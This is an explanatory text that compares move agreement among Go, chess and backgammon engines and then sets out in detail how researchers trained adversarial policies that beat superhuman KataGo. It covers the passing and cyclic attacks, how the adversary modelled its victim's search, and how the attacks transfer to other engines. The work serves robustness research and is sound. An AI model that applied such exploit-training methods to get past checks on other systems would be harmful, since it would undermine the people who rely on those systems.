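Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, measured agreement between two of their own networks. The first, a prototype, beat four of the world's top 30 professionals in all 20 games. They later trained a stronger network from scratch with a somewhat different procedure, and checked how often the prototype would have predicted the moves in its self-play games. Agreement levelled off at different rates for moves 1 to 60, 61 to 120 and 121 to 180, which they attribute to the greater ambiguity of early moves.

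They also compared the new network with professionals, using 1,000 games from 2011 to 2015. The match rate reached about 46 per cent after 125,000 training steps and stayed there through 1.5 million steps, even though the network became much stronger. The later improvement evidently did not come from predicting professionals better.

A network can also change a good deal during a single training run. The new network's win rate against fixed opponents rose overall but kept swinging up and down, even after Tian and colleagues reduced the size of the training updates. Its handling of ladders also fluctuated. A ladder is a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board, and its outcome may depend on a single distant stone. So if two projects' networks disagree about a move, part of the reason may be when each project saved its network.

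### Match rates between chess engines

Chess has many more measured match rates, nearly all from hobbyists using similarity tests like Dailey's. To interpret these rates, we need to know roughly how low and how high they can go. A 2019 rebel13.nl test covered 135 alpha-beta engines, with their search limited to one move ahead. Apparently unrelated engines chose the same move in 30 to 40 per cent of positions, about what we would expect if they picked at random from three sensible moves each time.

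The upper limit on agreement between engines is well below 100 per cent, because even the same engine doesn't always choose the same move when it searches a position again. In Schröder's thread *SIM new version* (2019), a contributor ran Stockfish 10 twice with a fifth of a second per position, and the two runs chose the same move in only 64.5 per cent of positions. A similar test in Laskos and Ferdy's *Can the sardine! NNUE clobbers SF* (2020), with a fiftieth of a second, gave 68.7 per cent. Small differences in timing presumably change how far the search gets, which can change the choice between nearly equal moves.

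The most informative comparison is Laskos's *Maybe not the best diversity of strongest chess engines under development*, from November 2020, soon after Stockfish adopted NNUE. It covers 17 combinations of engine, network and time limit. The table gives the match rates with Leela at a tenth of a second per position.

| Engine | Evaluation | Match with Leela, % |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | Handwritten | 36.0 |
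| Stockfish 8 | Handwritten | 54.0 |
| Stockfish 11 | Handwritten | 57.3 |
| Stockfish 12 | NNUE | 66.3 |
| Komodo 14 | Handwritten | 54.4 |
| Komodo Dragon | NNUE | 64.2 |

Stockfish 12 agreed with Leela more often than with its own predecessor, Stockfish 11, whose moves it matched in 56.4 per cent of positions. Similarly, Komodo's neural version, Dragon, agreed with Leela in 64.2 per cent of positions and with Komodo 14 in 54.0 per cent. For comparison, two different networks running in Leela's program agreed in 77.5 per cent.

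Greater strength is unlikely to explain the whole jump. Over more than three years, the improvements from Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 11 raised its agreement with Leela's moves by only 3 points, while the next version raised it by 9. Shared data is not an obvious explanation either, because the Stockfish networks of 2020 learned from Stockfish's own scores. Networks may evaluate positions more accurately than handwritten rules do, and so find the same good moves, or they may share tendencies that have little to do with accuracy.

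An earlier test by Laskos, in *Policy determining quiet early opening preferences of Leela*, provides a little evidence. It used positions from quiet grandmaster openings and from Chess960, whose shuffled starting positions neither network had trained on. Each engine had half a second per position, except when Leela played from its policy alone.

| Pair | Standard openings, % | Chess960, % |
|---|---|---|
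| Leela and Stockfish 12 | 63.9 | 43.1 |
| Leela and Stockfish 11 | 52.8 | 45.3 |
| Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12 | 52.8 | 39.4 |
| Leela with and without search | 80.4 | 47.0 |

Every rate was lower in Chess960, perhaps because those positions have more good moves. But the match between Leela and Stockfish 12 fell by about 21 points, compared with about 7 for Leela and Stockfish 11, so the two neural engines were no longer unusually similar. Their extra agreement therefore seems to depend on the kind of position they both learned from, even though they learned from different games.

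Laskos compares Leela's policy in familiar openings to an opening book, because the search rarely overruled it there. But the networks may be more accurate in familiar positions, so the game itself could still explain why they agree. A fuller test would check whether the moves that only the neural engines agree on are better.

### What shared code and networks add

Engines with shared ancestry choose the same moves more often, but the similarity gradually declines as they are developed further. In rebel13.nl's tests, with search limited to one move, versions of Stockfish about a year apart matched on 74 per cent of positions on average. The match rate fell to 50 per cent for versions five years apart and 39 per cent for versions nine years apart, which is about the same as for unrelated engines.

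Some engines with different names matched more closely than that. Fire 7.1 chose the same move as Stockfish 7 in 78 per cent of positions. Shredder gained 325 Elo points between versions 12 and 13, and its highest match with a recent Stockfish rose from 45 to 65 per cent. Rebel13.nl suspects that several programmers had borrowed from stronger evaluation functions. A high match doesn't prove borrowing, because similar ideas and automated tuning can also produce one, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki. But *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections*, an earlier forum study, found that nearly every group of similar engines included one whose source code was public. If engines converged mainly because programmers independently found the same good ideas, such groups should also form without a public engine.

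In FireFather's later *sim03* table, which covers versions up to Stockfish 15, the closest pairs are mostly Stockfish versions and engines built from Stockfish's code, which matched on 60 to 65 per cent of moves. Most of the other neural engines matched their closest counterpart on 50 to 57 per cent. Leela's closest match, at 55.7 per cent, was Fat Fritz, another network running in Leela's program, so Stockfish 15 must have matched Leela less often than that, despite having trained on its data. This suggests that training on another engine's games doesn't necessarily make an engine choose the same moves. It doesn't show that Stockfish and Leela became less similar over time, because the positions and settings differ from those Laskos used.

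Match rates also depend on both the network and the search. In the November 2020 test, Stockfish 12 chose the same move as a copy of itself running a different network, Night Nurse, in 62.6 per cent of positions, slightly less often than it matched Leela. To isolate the networks, rebel13.nl's *NNUE Research Project* (2021) compared engines' scores instead of their moves, using the root-mean-square difference (the square root of the average squared gap). Stockfish 12 and Stockfish 13 differed by about 60. Fat Fritz 2, a commercial engine based on Stockfish's code, differed from Stockfish 13 by less, about 51. Igel 2.8, whose network was descended from Night Nurse, differed from Stockfish 12 by about 109.

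Engines still borrow networks often enough that the people who run rating lists object. *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (Banks, Torsello and colleagues, 2026) records that in June 2026 a tester declined to rate a new engine until its programmer removed Stockfish's networks. The programmer trained a replacement from scratch, which was a little weaker. Original training data may produce more variety. *Beyond Stockfish and Leela*, a 2025 slide deck, reports an initial impression that PlentyChess, which is trained on its own data, evaluates positions very differently from Stockfish, but it gives no measurements.

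### Which verdicts survive more search?

When two engines choose different moves, one of them may not have searched enough. KataGo's opening books for the 9-by-9 board show how one engine's evaluations change as it searches further. The books are large trees of opening positions that KataGo has analysed at length, and older versions are still available for comparison. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the latest edition contains about 70 per cent more data than the 2024 edition.

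The great majority of openings that the old books judged drawn are still draws. Most moves that already looked bad now look worse, with winning chances even closer to 0 or 100 per cent. The large swings are mostly among side moves that had looked close to a draw but had winning chances a few percentage points worse than the best move's. Some of these turned out to lose. One move went the other way, from probably losing to possibly drawing. Complete reversals, from a win to a loss, occurred only deep in the tree, and according to the update, no major opening is known to have been refuted by more search.

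The expected score often suggested that a draw was fragile. A move's winning chance could be close to a draw while its expected score was clearly worse than the main move's. This suggests that two engines should agree on the main line and on obvious mistakes, but disagree about moves that barely hold the draw.

More search also overturned a verdict on the first move. KataGo had earlier rated the 3-4 point as a probably optimal but difficult first move. *KataGo 9x9 opening book is up now!*, the announcement of the first book, says that the move is now probably suboptimal, but that deeper analysis or the discovery of a blind spot might change the verdict again. The same caution applies to all the stable verdicts, because they come from KataGo's own searches and a consistent error by the engine would also look stable.

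### Backgammon programs

Years before AlphaZero, several developers separately built backgammon programs that learned from self-play with small neural networks. *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* describes two studies in which Michael Depreli collected positions where the programs disagreed. He settled each disagreement with a rollout, in which a program plays the position out many times with random dice and compares the average results.

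In the 2010 study, Snowie and GNU Backgammon played 500 games, and four programs analysed every decision. At least one program disagreed with the others on 4,903 of them. If the published error rates are in the usual unit, thousandths of a point per decision, they imply about 38,500 decisions in total, so all four programs agreed on roughly seven out of eight. Obvious decisions about whether to double the stakes probably account for much of that agreement. The disagreements usually made little difference. Even the program with the largest total error lost an average of only 0.014 points per disputed decision, where a plain win is worth one point.

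Depreli's method cannot detect errors that all the programs shared, because he checked only the positions where they disagreed. Later programs exposed some unnoticed errors. The book *Backgammon Boot Camp* relied on Snowie 3, and its publisher, Fortuitous Press, lists 26 positions where the newer eXtreme Gammon 2 contradicts the old result. Fifteen of them involve backgames, an unusual strategy in which a player stays far behind and waits for a late chance to hit an enemy piece. Eight of those 15 were doubling decisions, and Snowie 3 had underrated the player with the backgame in all eight.

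### Predicting one engine from another

Leela's policy, without any search, predicted Stockfish 12's moves better than Stockfish 12's own depth-one search did. In Laskos's standard chess openings, Leela's policy matched the move Stockfish chose after half a second 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.5 per cent for the depth-one search. In Chess960, both matched Stockfish's move less often, at 36.4 per cent for Leela's policy and 21.6 per cent for the depth-one search.

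In 2020, two strong neural engines with a short search chose the same move in about two-thirds of standard positions and in fewer than half of the unfamiliar ones. When several moves are nearly equal, an engine's choice is hard to predict, as the Ruy Lopez split shows, and the networks' random starting points can be enough to decide it. Someone who knows one engine well can therefore usually rule out most moves for another engine, but can be sure of its exact move only when the position leaves little choice.

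## How was KataGo beaten at superhuman strength?

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, looking for errors that rarely show up in ordinary play. The adversary won most of its games even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat any human, but the adversary itself lost to beginners.

KataGo's self-play training gave reason to expect the attack to fail. An idealized form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and although real self-play has no such guarantee, it should at least remove easily found weaknesses. Wang and colleagues picked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

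### What the attacker could do

The threat model, meaning what the attacker may know and do, limited the adversary to placing stones or passing, like any ordinary player. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and use the outputs, but it had no access to the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has at least this much access.

KataGo's network also stayed fixed, so it could not learn from its losses, while the adversary practised against it and its earlier versions for about a million games. Wang and colleagues tracked the attack's compute as well as its win rate, because with more compute than KataGo's developers had used, they might simply have built a stronger engine.

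### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary trained by playing against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. The adversary's small network started with random weights and used about a fiftieth as much compute as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

The adversary chose its moves with a modified MCTS. Ordinary MCTS models the opponent as playing like the engine itself, but an adversary needs to predict KataGo's actual moves, including its mistakes. The modified search therefore sampled a move from KataGo's policy whenever it was KataGo's turn, and used the normal formula on the adversary's turns. Suppose a trap has only one refutation, and KataGo's policy gives that move a probability of 2 per cent. An ordinary search looks for the opponent's best reply, so it rejects the trap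 once it finds the refutation. The modified search samples the refutation on only about one visit in 50, so it rates the trap highly.

This method predicts how KataGo would play without search. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each of those positions. If KataGo uses 4,096 visits and the adversary uses 600, this could require nearly 2.5 million network evaluations for each move the adversary makes. Wang and colleagues used that version only in smaller tests.

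An adversary with random weights would almost never beat the full KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions and moved to a later one each time it won more than half its games. In the main attack, once the adversary could beat KataGo's strongest network playing without search, they gave KataGo 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. The adversary had to win 75 per cent of its games before each of these increases.

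### The passing attack

The first adversary exploited the way Go games end. Play stops when both players pass in a row, and human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Games between computers need an automatic rule, and Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, the most common rule set in KataGo's training. Under these rules, a player gets no points for an empty area that also touches the opponent's stones, even if those stones are dead.

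The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo have the rest of the board, and scattered a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed first. The adversary then passed too, ending the game, and won because its whole corner counted while most of KataGo's area did not.

This worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. The training took 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its last move. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

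In *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, several Go players objected that the adversary had won on a technicality, since KataGo would have won the same games under the rules people use. One of the paper's authors replied that KataGo had trained under the kind of scoring used in those games and that its network receives the current rules as an input. Another participant answered that such positions may have been too rare in training for the network to learn from them, and that a little search solves the problem anyway. The network did make an error, but it mattered little in practice. Even when the adversary predicted KataGo's search exactly, the adversary's win rate fell from 88 per cent against 8 visits to 8 per cent against 16.

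The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when its remaining legal moves all lay inside territory that it could not lose. According to *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, they did this to keep later adversaries from getting stuck on the same trick. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched version won about 46 per cent of its games against the unpatched one.

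The patch did create a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in an area loses stones there. Both players should leave the area alone, but a player who is not allowed to pass can be forced to move there. One trial adversary learned to win this way. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested their main attack on the unpatched KataGo, to make sure it did not depend on the patch.

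### From the ring to the capture

For the main attack, the researchers trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary regularly beat KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, but it hardly ever won when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, it relied mostly on the cyclic attack, in which it leads KataGo to connect stones in a closed ring, called a cyclic group, and then captures them. It took nearly 500 million steps to win consistently against an opponent with search.

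A ring of stones in Go is no safer than any other group. To survive, it needs two eyes, a connection to a safe group, or a capture that breaks through the stones surrounding it.

*Game analysis*, also on the project's website, follows one typical game with commentary by Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur on the team. A patched KataGo using 1,600 visits plays Black, and the adversary plays White.

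White begins with such poor moves that KataGo's estimated chance of winning exceeds 90 per cent by move 9. Pelrine agrees that a strong human in Black's position would have a large advantage. White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to Black.

At move 20, White starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board. Good players would call this group dead, and Black doesn't need to use moves to capture it, because a dead group normally comes off the board sooner or later.

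From move 74, White uses these "dead" stones to help surround Black. Over more than 100 moves, White builds an outer wall around Black's stones in the top left. Black's stones there join into a ring, with white stones inside and outside it. The white stones inside are harmless while the ring has a way out. But as the outer wall closes, the ring increasingly needs eyes of its own, and the white stones inside take up space where it could have made them.

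Until move 189, Black can still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone who has played for only a few months might find it. Black plays elsewhere, and after White's move 189 the ring can no longer escape. The game goes on for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

A single capture can decide the game because each captured point stops counting for Black and starts counting for White. Capturing a ring of 50 stones therefore changes the margin by about 100 points.

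### Win rates, search and compute

The table gives the cyclic adversary's results, with 600 visits per move for the adversary in every game.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
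| Unpatched | 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 36 of 50 (72%) |

Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman somewhere above 128 visits, and that with 512 it is more than 600 Elo points above the best human. These estimates are rough because they rest on a long chain of matches between engines, but 4,096 visits is far enough above the threshold for KataGo to be superhuman even if they are well off. With ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

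The attack tends to either succeed or fail completely. In the sample games in *Cyclic attack* against KataGo at ten million visits, the adversary won by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and its two losses were by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

More search helps KataGo, but only up to a point. The win rates against one million and ten million visits are both clearly below the rate against 4,096 visits, but they come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. Pelrine also picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each the last position in which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But in five similar positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it chose a losing move even after a billion visits.

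One reason is that the adversary had learned to set its traps earlier. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with less search, the shortest route to the capture averaged 6.4 moves from KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In 25 wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4. KataGo's search can correct the mistake once it reaches the capture, because the rules then remove the stones. Until then, the search mostly averages the estimates of a network that misjudges the ring.

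Training the cyclic adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days, or about six years, on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. That is about 14 per cent of the estimate for KataGo, which is a minimum, so the true share may be lower. The adversary played less than 2 per cent as many training games as KataGo, but the later games needed a lot of compute because KataGo searched for longer in them. A version with about half the training compute won 94 per cent of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

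### An exploit, not stronger play

According to *Human games*, Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The adversary must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo, because it loses to novices. If its 97.3 per cent win rate against KataGo reflected overall playing strength, it would be more than 600 Elo points above KataGo and over a thousand above the best human, and it would almost never lose to a novice.

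The test was not entirely fair to the adversary, which predicted its human opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of people would have changed the results much. Other evidence suggests that the adversary won through an exploit. More search makes a normal engine stronger, but giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not raise its win rate and may have lowered it. It also won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the sizes on which it built its rings.

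Strange play alone is not enough to beat KataGo. The researchers tried simple programs that played random moves, kept to the edge or mirrored KataGo's moves, and none of them did well against the patched version. The cyclic attack is a more specific strategy that a person can learn. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo at 100,000 visits without a computer's help.

### KataGo's estimates during the game

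For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chance stays above 99 per cent. It then collapses, often only one move before the capture. Until the adversary's decisive move, the high estimate is correct in the sense that KataGo would win with good play, but wrong as a prediction of how KataGo will play. After that move, the position is lost and any high estimate is false.

In another game from *Game analysis*, with 4,096 visits for KataGo, the estimate swung back and forth:

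| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Below 1% |
| 254 | Above 99% |
| 266 | Below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Below 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273. A ko fight was going on during these swings in KataGo's estimates, and KataGo's search presumably reached the capture on some turns and missed it on others. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. Its network was far smaller than KataGo's but had trained on many such games, so KataGo's poorer judgment of them is unlikely to be due to the size of its network.

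KataGo's wins against the adversary don't show that it recognized the danger. Pelrine examined ten of them and found a ring, or a ring missing one stone, in every game. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but made a mistake, in some cases because it had not predicted KataGo's defense. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but its moves would also have made sense for a player with a big lead who was just finishing the game.

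### The difference in layer 26

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself causes the misjudgment by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. The change affected the score by at most one point and did not alter the best move or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that KataGo's evaluation responds to the closed ring, and not just to a crowded or unusual board.

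They then looked for the difference inside the network. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, about two-thirds of the way through, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the positions with and without a closed ring. No earlier layer had a similar difference. When the researchers made a similar small change to a position whose ring was already broken, the channels in layer 26 did not differ in this way.

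The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with a later one on the same cyclic position. The later network had trained on games that started in such positions, which the KataGo project added to its training in December 2022. *Early adversarial training* reports that this training stopped the original adversary, but not one that had trained further.

None of this shows that the channels cause the mistake. They might correctly detect a ring, with the error arising in how a later layer uses that signal. They might also pass on an error from earlier in the network, since the original and later networks already began to differ clearly around layer 21. Wang and colleagues say the channels may be only the part most strongly affected, not the root cause. They also studied only a few positions, which they chose or constructed by hand.

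Activation patching, which Jenner and colleagues used on Leela's network, would be a stronger test. It would replace the values of these channels in a position with a closed ring with their values from the matching position without one. If KataGo then judged the closed ring accurately, that would show that its error depends on these channels, though not why training produced them.

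## Does the attack on KataGo work against other Go engines?

The cyclic attack works against several other Go engines, but the adversary trained to beat KataGo rarely beats them. It won about one game in 16 against Leela Zero and one in 28 against ELF OpenGo. People who understand the strategy have done much better, and several engines misjudge cyclic groups even when nobody is using the attack. The adversary's win rate seems to be low mostly because it had adapted so closely to KataGo.

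### The adversary without further training

Wang and colleagues played their finished adversary against the final networks of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without training it against either. Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move. ELF OpenGo had 80,000, the same number that a weaker prototype of ELF OpenGo had used to beat top professionals. At these settings, both engines won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, roughly the level at which KataGo becomes superhuman.

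The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. The 95 per cent intervals are roughly 3 to 12 per cent and 1 to 8 per cent, so these results don't show that Leela Zero is more vulnerable.

Even a 3.5 per cent win rate is far higher than a player this weak would achieve in normal play. A player who scores 3.5 per cent is normally about 575 Elo points below the opponent, and anyone that close to a superhuman engine would be a strong professional. The adversary loses to novices, so it can only have won by exploiting a weakness, and the researchers report that it used the cyclic attack in the games it won.

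*Transfer*, a page on the project's website, lists two of the wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. The board has 361 points and White gets 6.5 points of komi, so these are the exact margins by which Black and White, respectively, would win if they owned the whole board. The games lasted 625 and 778 moves. The researchers had switched off resignation, so Leela Zero presumably kept playing long after the games were lost.

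The amount of search doesn't explain why the adversary did so much worse against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo than against KataGo. It won 82 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo used a million visits, far more than either of the other engines used.

### The strategy in human hands

Kellin Pelrine learned the attack from the adversary's games and also used it unaided against other engines. Playing White, Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. By move 61, White had a small group in the upper right for Leela Zero to surround. At move 95, Pelrine passed up a safe connecting move and began to enclose the ring of stones forming around that group. The enclosure was complete by move 156, but Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the groups around it. It did not, and it lost the ring and resigned at move 199.

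*Human games* reports that Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Nine games are too few for a precise win rate, but even the low end of a 95 per cent interval, about 30 per cent, is well above the adversary's 6.1 per cent. However, Leela Zero searched less in these games than it did against the adversary.

The strategy also worked on versions of KataGo that the adversary had not trained against. The KataGo that Pelrine beat at 100,000 visits used a newer network that Wu had prepared for a tournament. Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games were against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS server. Pelrine captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, and a professional given that many would almost never lose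 to anyone.

Wang and colleagues report that human players outside their team have used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and SAI. They don't say how many games these players needed, so these wins show that the attack can succeed against each engine but not how reliably. The win against SAI adds less evidence than the others because SAI is a modified Leela Zero.

### The same misjudgement in test positions

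A game tests both whether the opponent can lead an engine into a cyclic position and whether the engine misjudges that position. David Wu, KataGo's developer, tested the second directly by setting up cyclic positions by hand and checking the policies and values that the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo gave for them. He reported that all three networks badly misjudged the cyclic groups, as KataGo's does.

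This is probably the best evidence that the engines share an error, because it doesn't depend on an attacker's skill. It also adds a third engine, MiniGo. But Wu didn't report the number of positions or the size of the errors, so it's impossible to calculate error consistency or tell whether one network gets more of the positions right than another.

The evidence is weaker for the two closed Chinese engines, Golaxy and FineArt. A Bilibili video shows cyclic positions that both engines and KataGo misjudge, but Wang's team had not confirmed this when they first discussed it. A misjudged test position also doesn't prove that an opponent could reach such a position from an empty board. A human win against FineArt has been reported, but Wang and colleagues list none against Golaxy. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by part of the same team,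 still lists both engines as vulnerable.

The table summarises the evidence for each engine.

| Engine | Wins by KataGo's adversary | Wins by people | Misjudged test positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | Pelrine, 6 of 9 at 4,096 visits; also others | Yes, according to Wu |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | Others, number unknown | Yes, according to Wu |
| MiniGo | Not tested | None reported | Yes, according to Wu |
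| SAI | Not tested | Others, number unknown | None reported |
| FineArt | Not tested | Others, number unknown | Yes, in a video |
| Golaxy | Not tested | None reported | Yes, in a video |

### Why does the adversary win so rarely?

The adversary doesn't beat all of these engines, even if they all misjudge rings. An experienced Go player explained why in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a LessWrong post about the attack. For most of the game, the adversary has a losing position, and its opponent has many winning moves. Engines choose differently among these nearly equal moves, so one that doesn't detect the danger to its ring may still happen to play a move that saves it.

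The adversary had practised for about a million games against KataGo alone, so it could learn which of these moves KataGo tends to play. Suppose one way of setting the trap can be spoiled by three replies, and another way by ten. The first is safer against an unknown opponent. But if KataGo sometimes plays one of the three and never plays any of the ten, training will favour the second, which is the worse choice against Leela Zero.

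A small difference in how two engines play can produce a large difference in how often the attack beats them. Suppose the engine under attack has 30 chances in a game to spoil the attack by accident. If KataGo avoids the spoiling move 99.9 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds in 0.999³⁰, or about 97 per cent, of games. If another engine avoids it 90 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds in 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real chances would not be independent, but they show that the attack's win rates against two engines with the same blind spot could differ as much as its win rates against KataGo and ELF OpenGo.

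The adversary's search made this worse. It predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network even when it was playing Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, because adapting it to their networks would have taken a lot of programming. The adversary also lost games against KataGo because of wrong predictions. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and Pelrine found that in five of those nine it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. Wang and colleagues returned to the last winning position in each of the five and let the adversary simulate KataGo's search instead of only its policy. With enough simulated visits, it found the right move every time.

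The commenter had also noticed that people attack differently from the adversary. Once people have a winning position, they usually close off every escape, including those the engine seems to miss. The adversary often leaves escapes open and blunders several times before it wins, since KataGo seldom exploited these mistakes in training. That would explain why Pelrine did so much better than the adversary against Leela Zero.

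Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo might instead have only a milder form of the flaw, judging most rings correctly and failing on a few. Wu's positions and Pelrine's six wins make this unlikely for Leela Zero. Pelrine won a smaller share of games against Leela Zero than against JBXKata005, but with so few games, the gap could easily be chance. A milder flaw is harder to rule out in ELF OpenGo, because nobody has published a win rate for people against it.

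Wu expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would win consistently, but nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest test used a new engine with a transformer network, which Tseng and colleagues trained through self-play. The original adversary won only 2.5 per cent of its games against this engine, but a version with further training won 78 per cent, even though the engine searched much more. In at least this case, the engine had a serious weakness despite the low rate of zero-shot transfer.

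### From one KataGo network to another

Attacks often fail to transfer even between networks from KataGo's own training run. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against an early network, from about a quarter of the way through the run, and another against the strongest network at the time. Regardless of the amount of search, each adversary did better against the network it had trained on. The adversary trained on the strongest network therefore did worse against the early one, even though the early one was much weaker at Go.

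The passing adversary became more specialised as it trained. At first it won more than 90 per cent of its games against both networks. By the end of training it almost always beat the strong network, but its win rate against the early one had fallen to about 22 per cent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that different networks have unique vulnerabilities, which is true if a vulnerability means a sequence of play that beats a particular network. But one of the team's own observations suggests that networks beaten by different sequences can still misjudge the same things. Before the main adversary settled on the cyclic attack, when it was capturing any large group short of liberties, it began to lose more often to a very early, very weak KataGo network. Pelrine's analysis of the games suggests that this network was no better at recognizing the danger but made more defensive moves when it was ahead,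 as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

The results are similar for networks that KataGo's developers had hardened by starting some training games from cyclic positions. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against one of these, for about half as much compute as the original training had taken. They then tested it on three networks, each with 4,096 visits:

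| KataGo network | Games won by the further-trained adversary |
|---|---|
| The hardened network it trained on | 188 of 400 (47%) |
| A sister network, also hardened | 51 of 400 (12.75%) |
| The original network, not hardened | 212 of 380 (56%) |

The sister network had a different design but learned from the same pool of games, including the same cyclic positions. The two networks should have much more in common than KataGo and ELF OpenGo do, yet the attack's win rate still fell by almost three quarters against the sister network. A win rate of 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, which comes from a separate project, is therefore not surprisingly low.

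Before its further training, the adversary had won 97.3 per cent of its games against the original network. Afterwards, its win rate against that network was about 41 points lower. The network had not changed, so its flaw was as bad as before, but the adversary had adapted to a different opponent. A win rate therefore depends on how well the adversary is adapted to its victim as well as on the victim's flaw.

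Attacks sometimes transfer better than this. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. They then played every adversary against every version of KataGo. New adversaries usually beat the older versions, so an adversary can learn new tricks without losing its ability to beat earlier opponents. Older adversaries usually lost to newer versions with at least 16 visits, because those versions had trained on games against them. All of the adversaries used some form of the cyclic attack, with differences in the size and position of the ring that would hardly matter to a human defender.

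### DeepMind's attack on AlphaZero

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), from around the same time, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind used a method much like Wang's to train a player to beat a different engine, their own replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues cite a later version of the work, in which the player won 90 per cent of its games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica with 800 visits is somewhere between a top-300 professional and slightly superhuman.

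It is unclear whether this was the cyclic attack. The 2020 version of the paper describes something closer to the passing attack on KataGo. The player avoided passing until the board was nearly full. Then both sides passed, and AlphaZero lost under computer scoring, although it would have won under the rules people use. AlphaZero's network had rated passing as a certain win. In one case the search lowered the estimated chance of winning to 23 per cent, but by then passing had received so many visits that AlphaZero passed anyway. Timbers and colleagues guess that such final boards appeared only at the start of the network's training, and that it later lost the ability to score them.

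The 2023 LessWrong post calls the two teams' exploits distinct and treats this as strong evidence that AlphaZero's approach is intrinsically vulnerable. When a reader questioned whether they were distinct, Adam Gleave, one of Wang's co-authors, replied that the final board in the 2020 paper doesn't look like the result of capturing a large ring. But he regretted that the DeepMind team had not published full games from their later attack.

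If the exploits are distinct, they show that two engines of the same type can both be exploited, but not that the engines share an error. If the DeepMind exploit is a version of the passing attack, the engines do share an error, though a less interesting one that matters only under computer scoring.

Neither possibility shows whether the AlphaZero replica also misjudges rings. Another participant in the discussion suggested that DeepMind's player might have found the cyclic attack if it had first been forced to give up the easier exploit. Training does little to push an adversary toward a second flaw while the first still wins, and the adversary trained against KataGo found the cyclic attack after Wang and colleagues patched KataGo against an easier one.

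### Boards with extra stones

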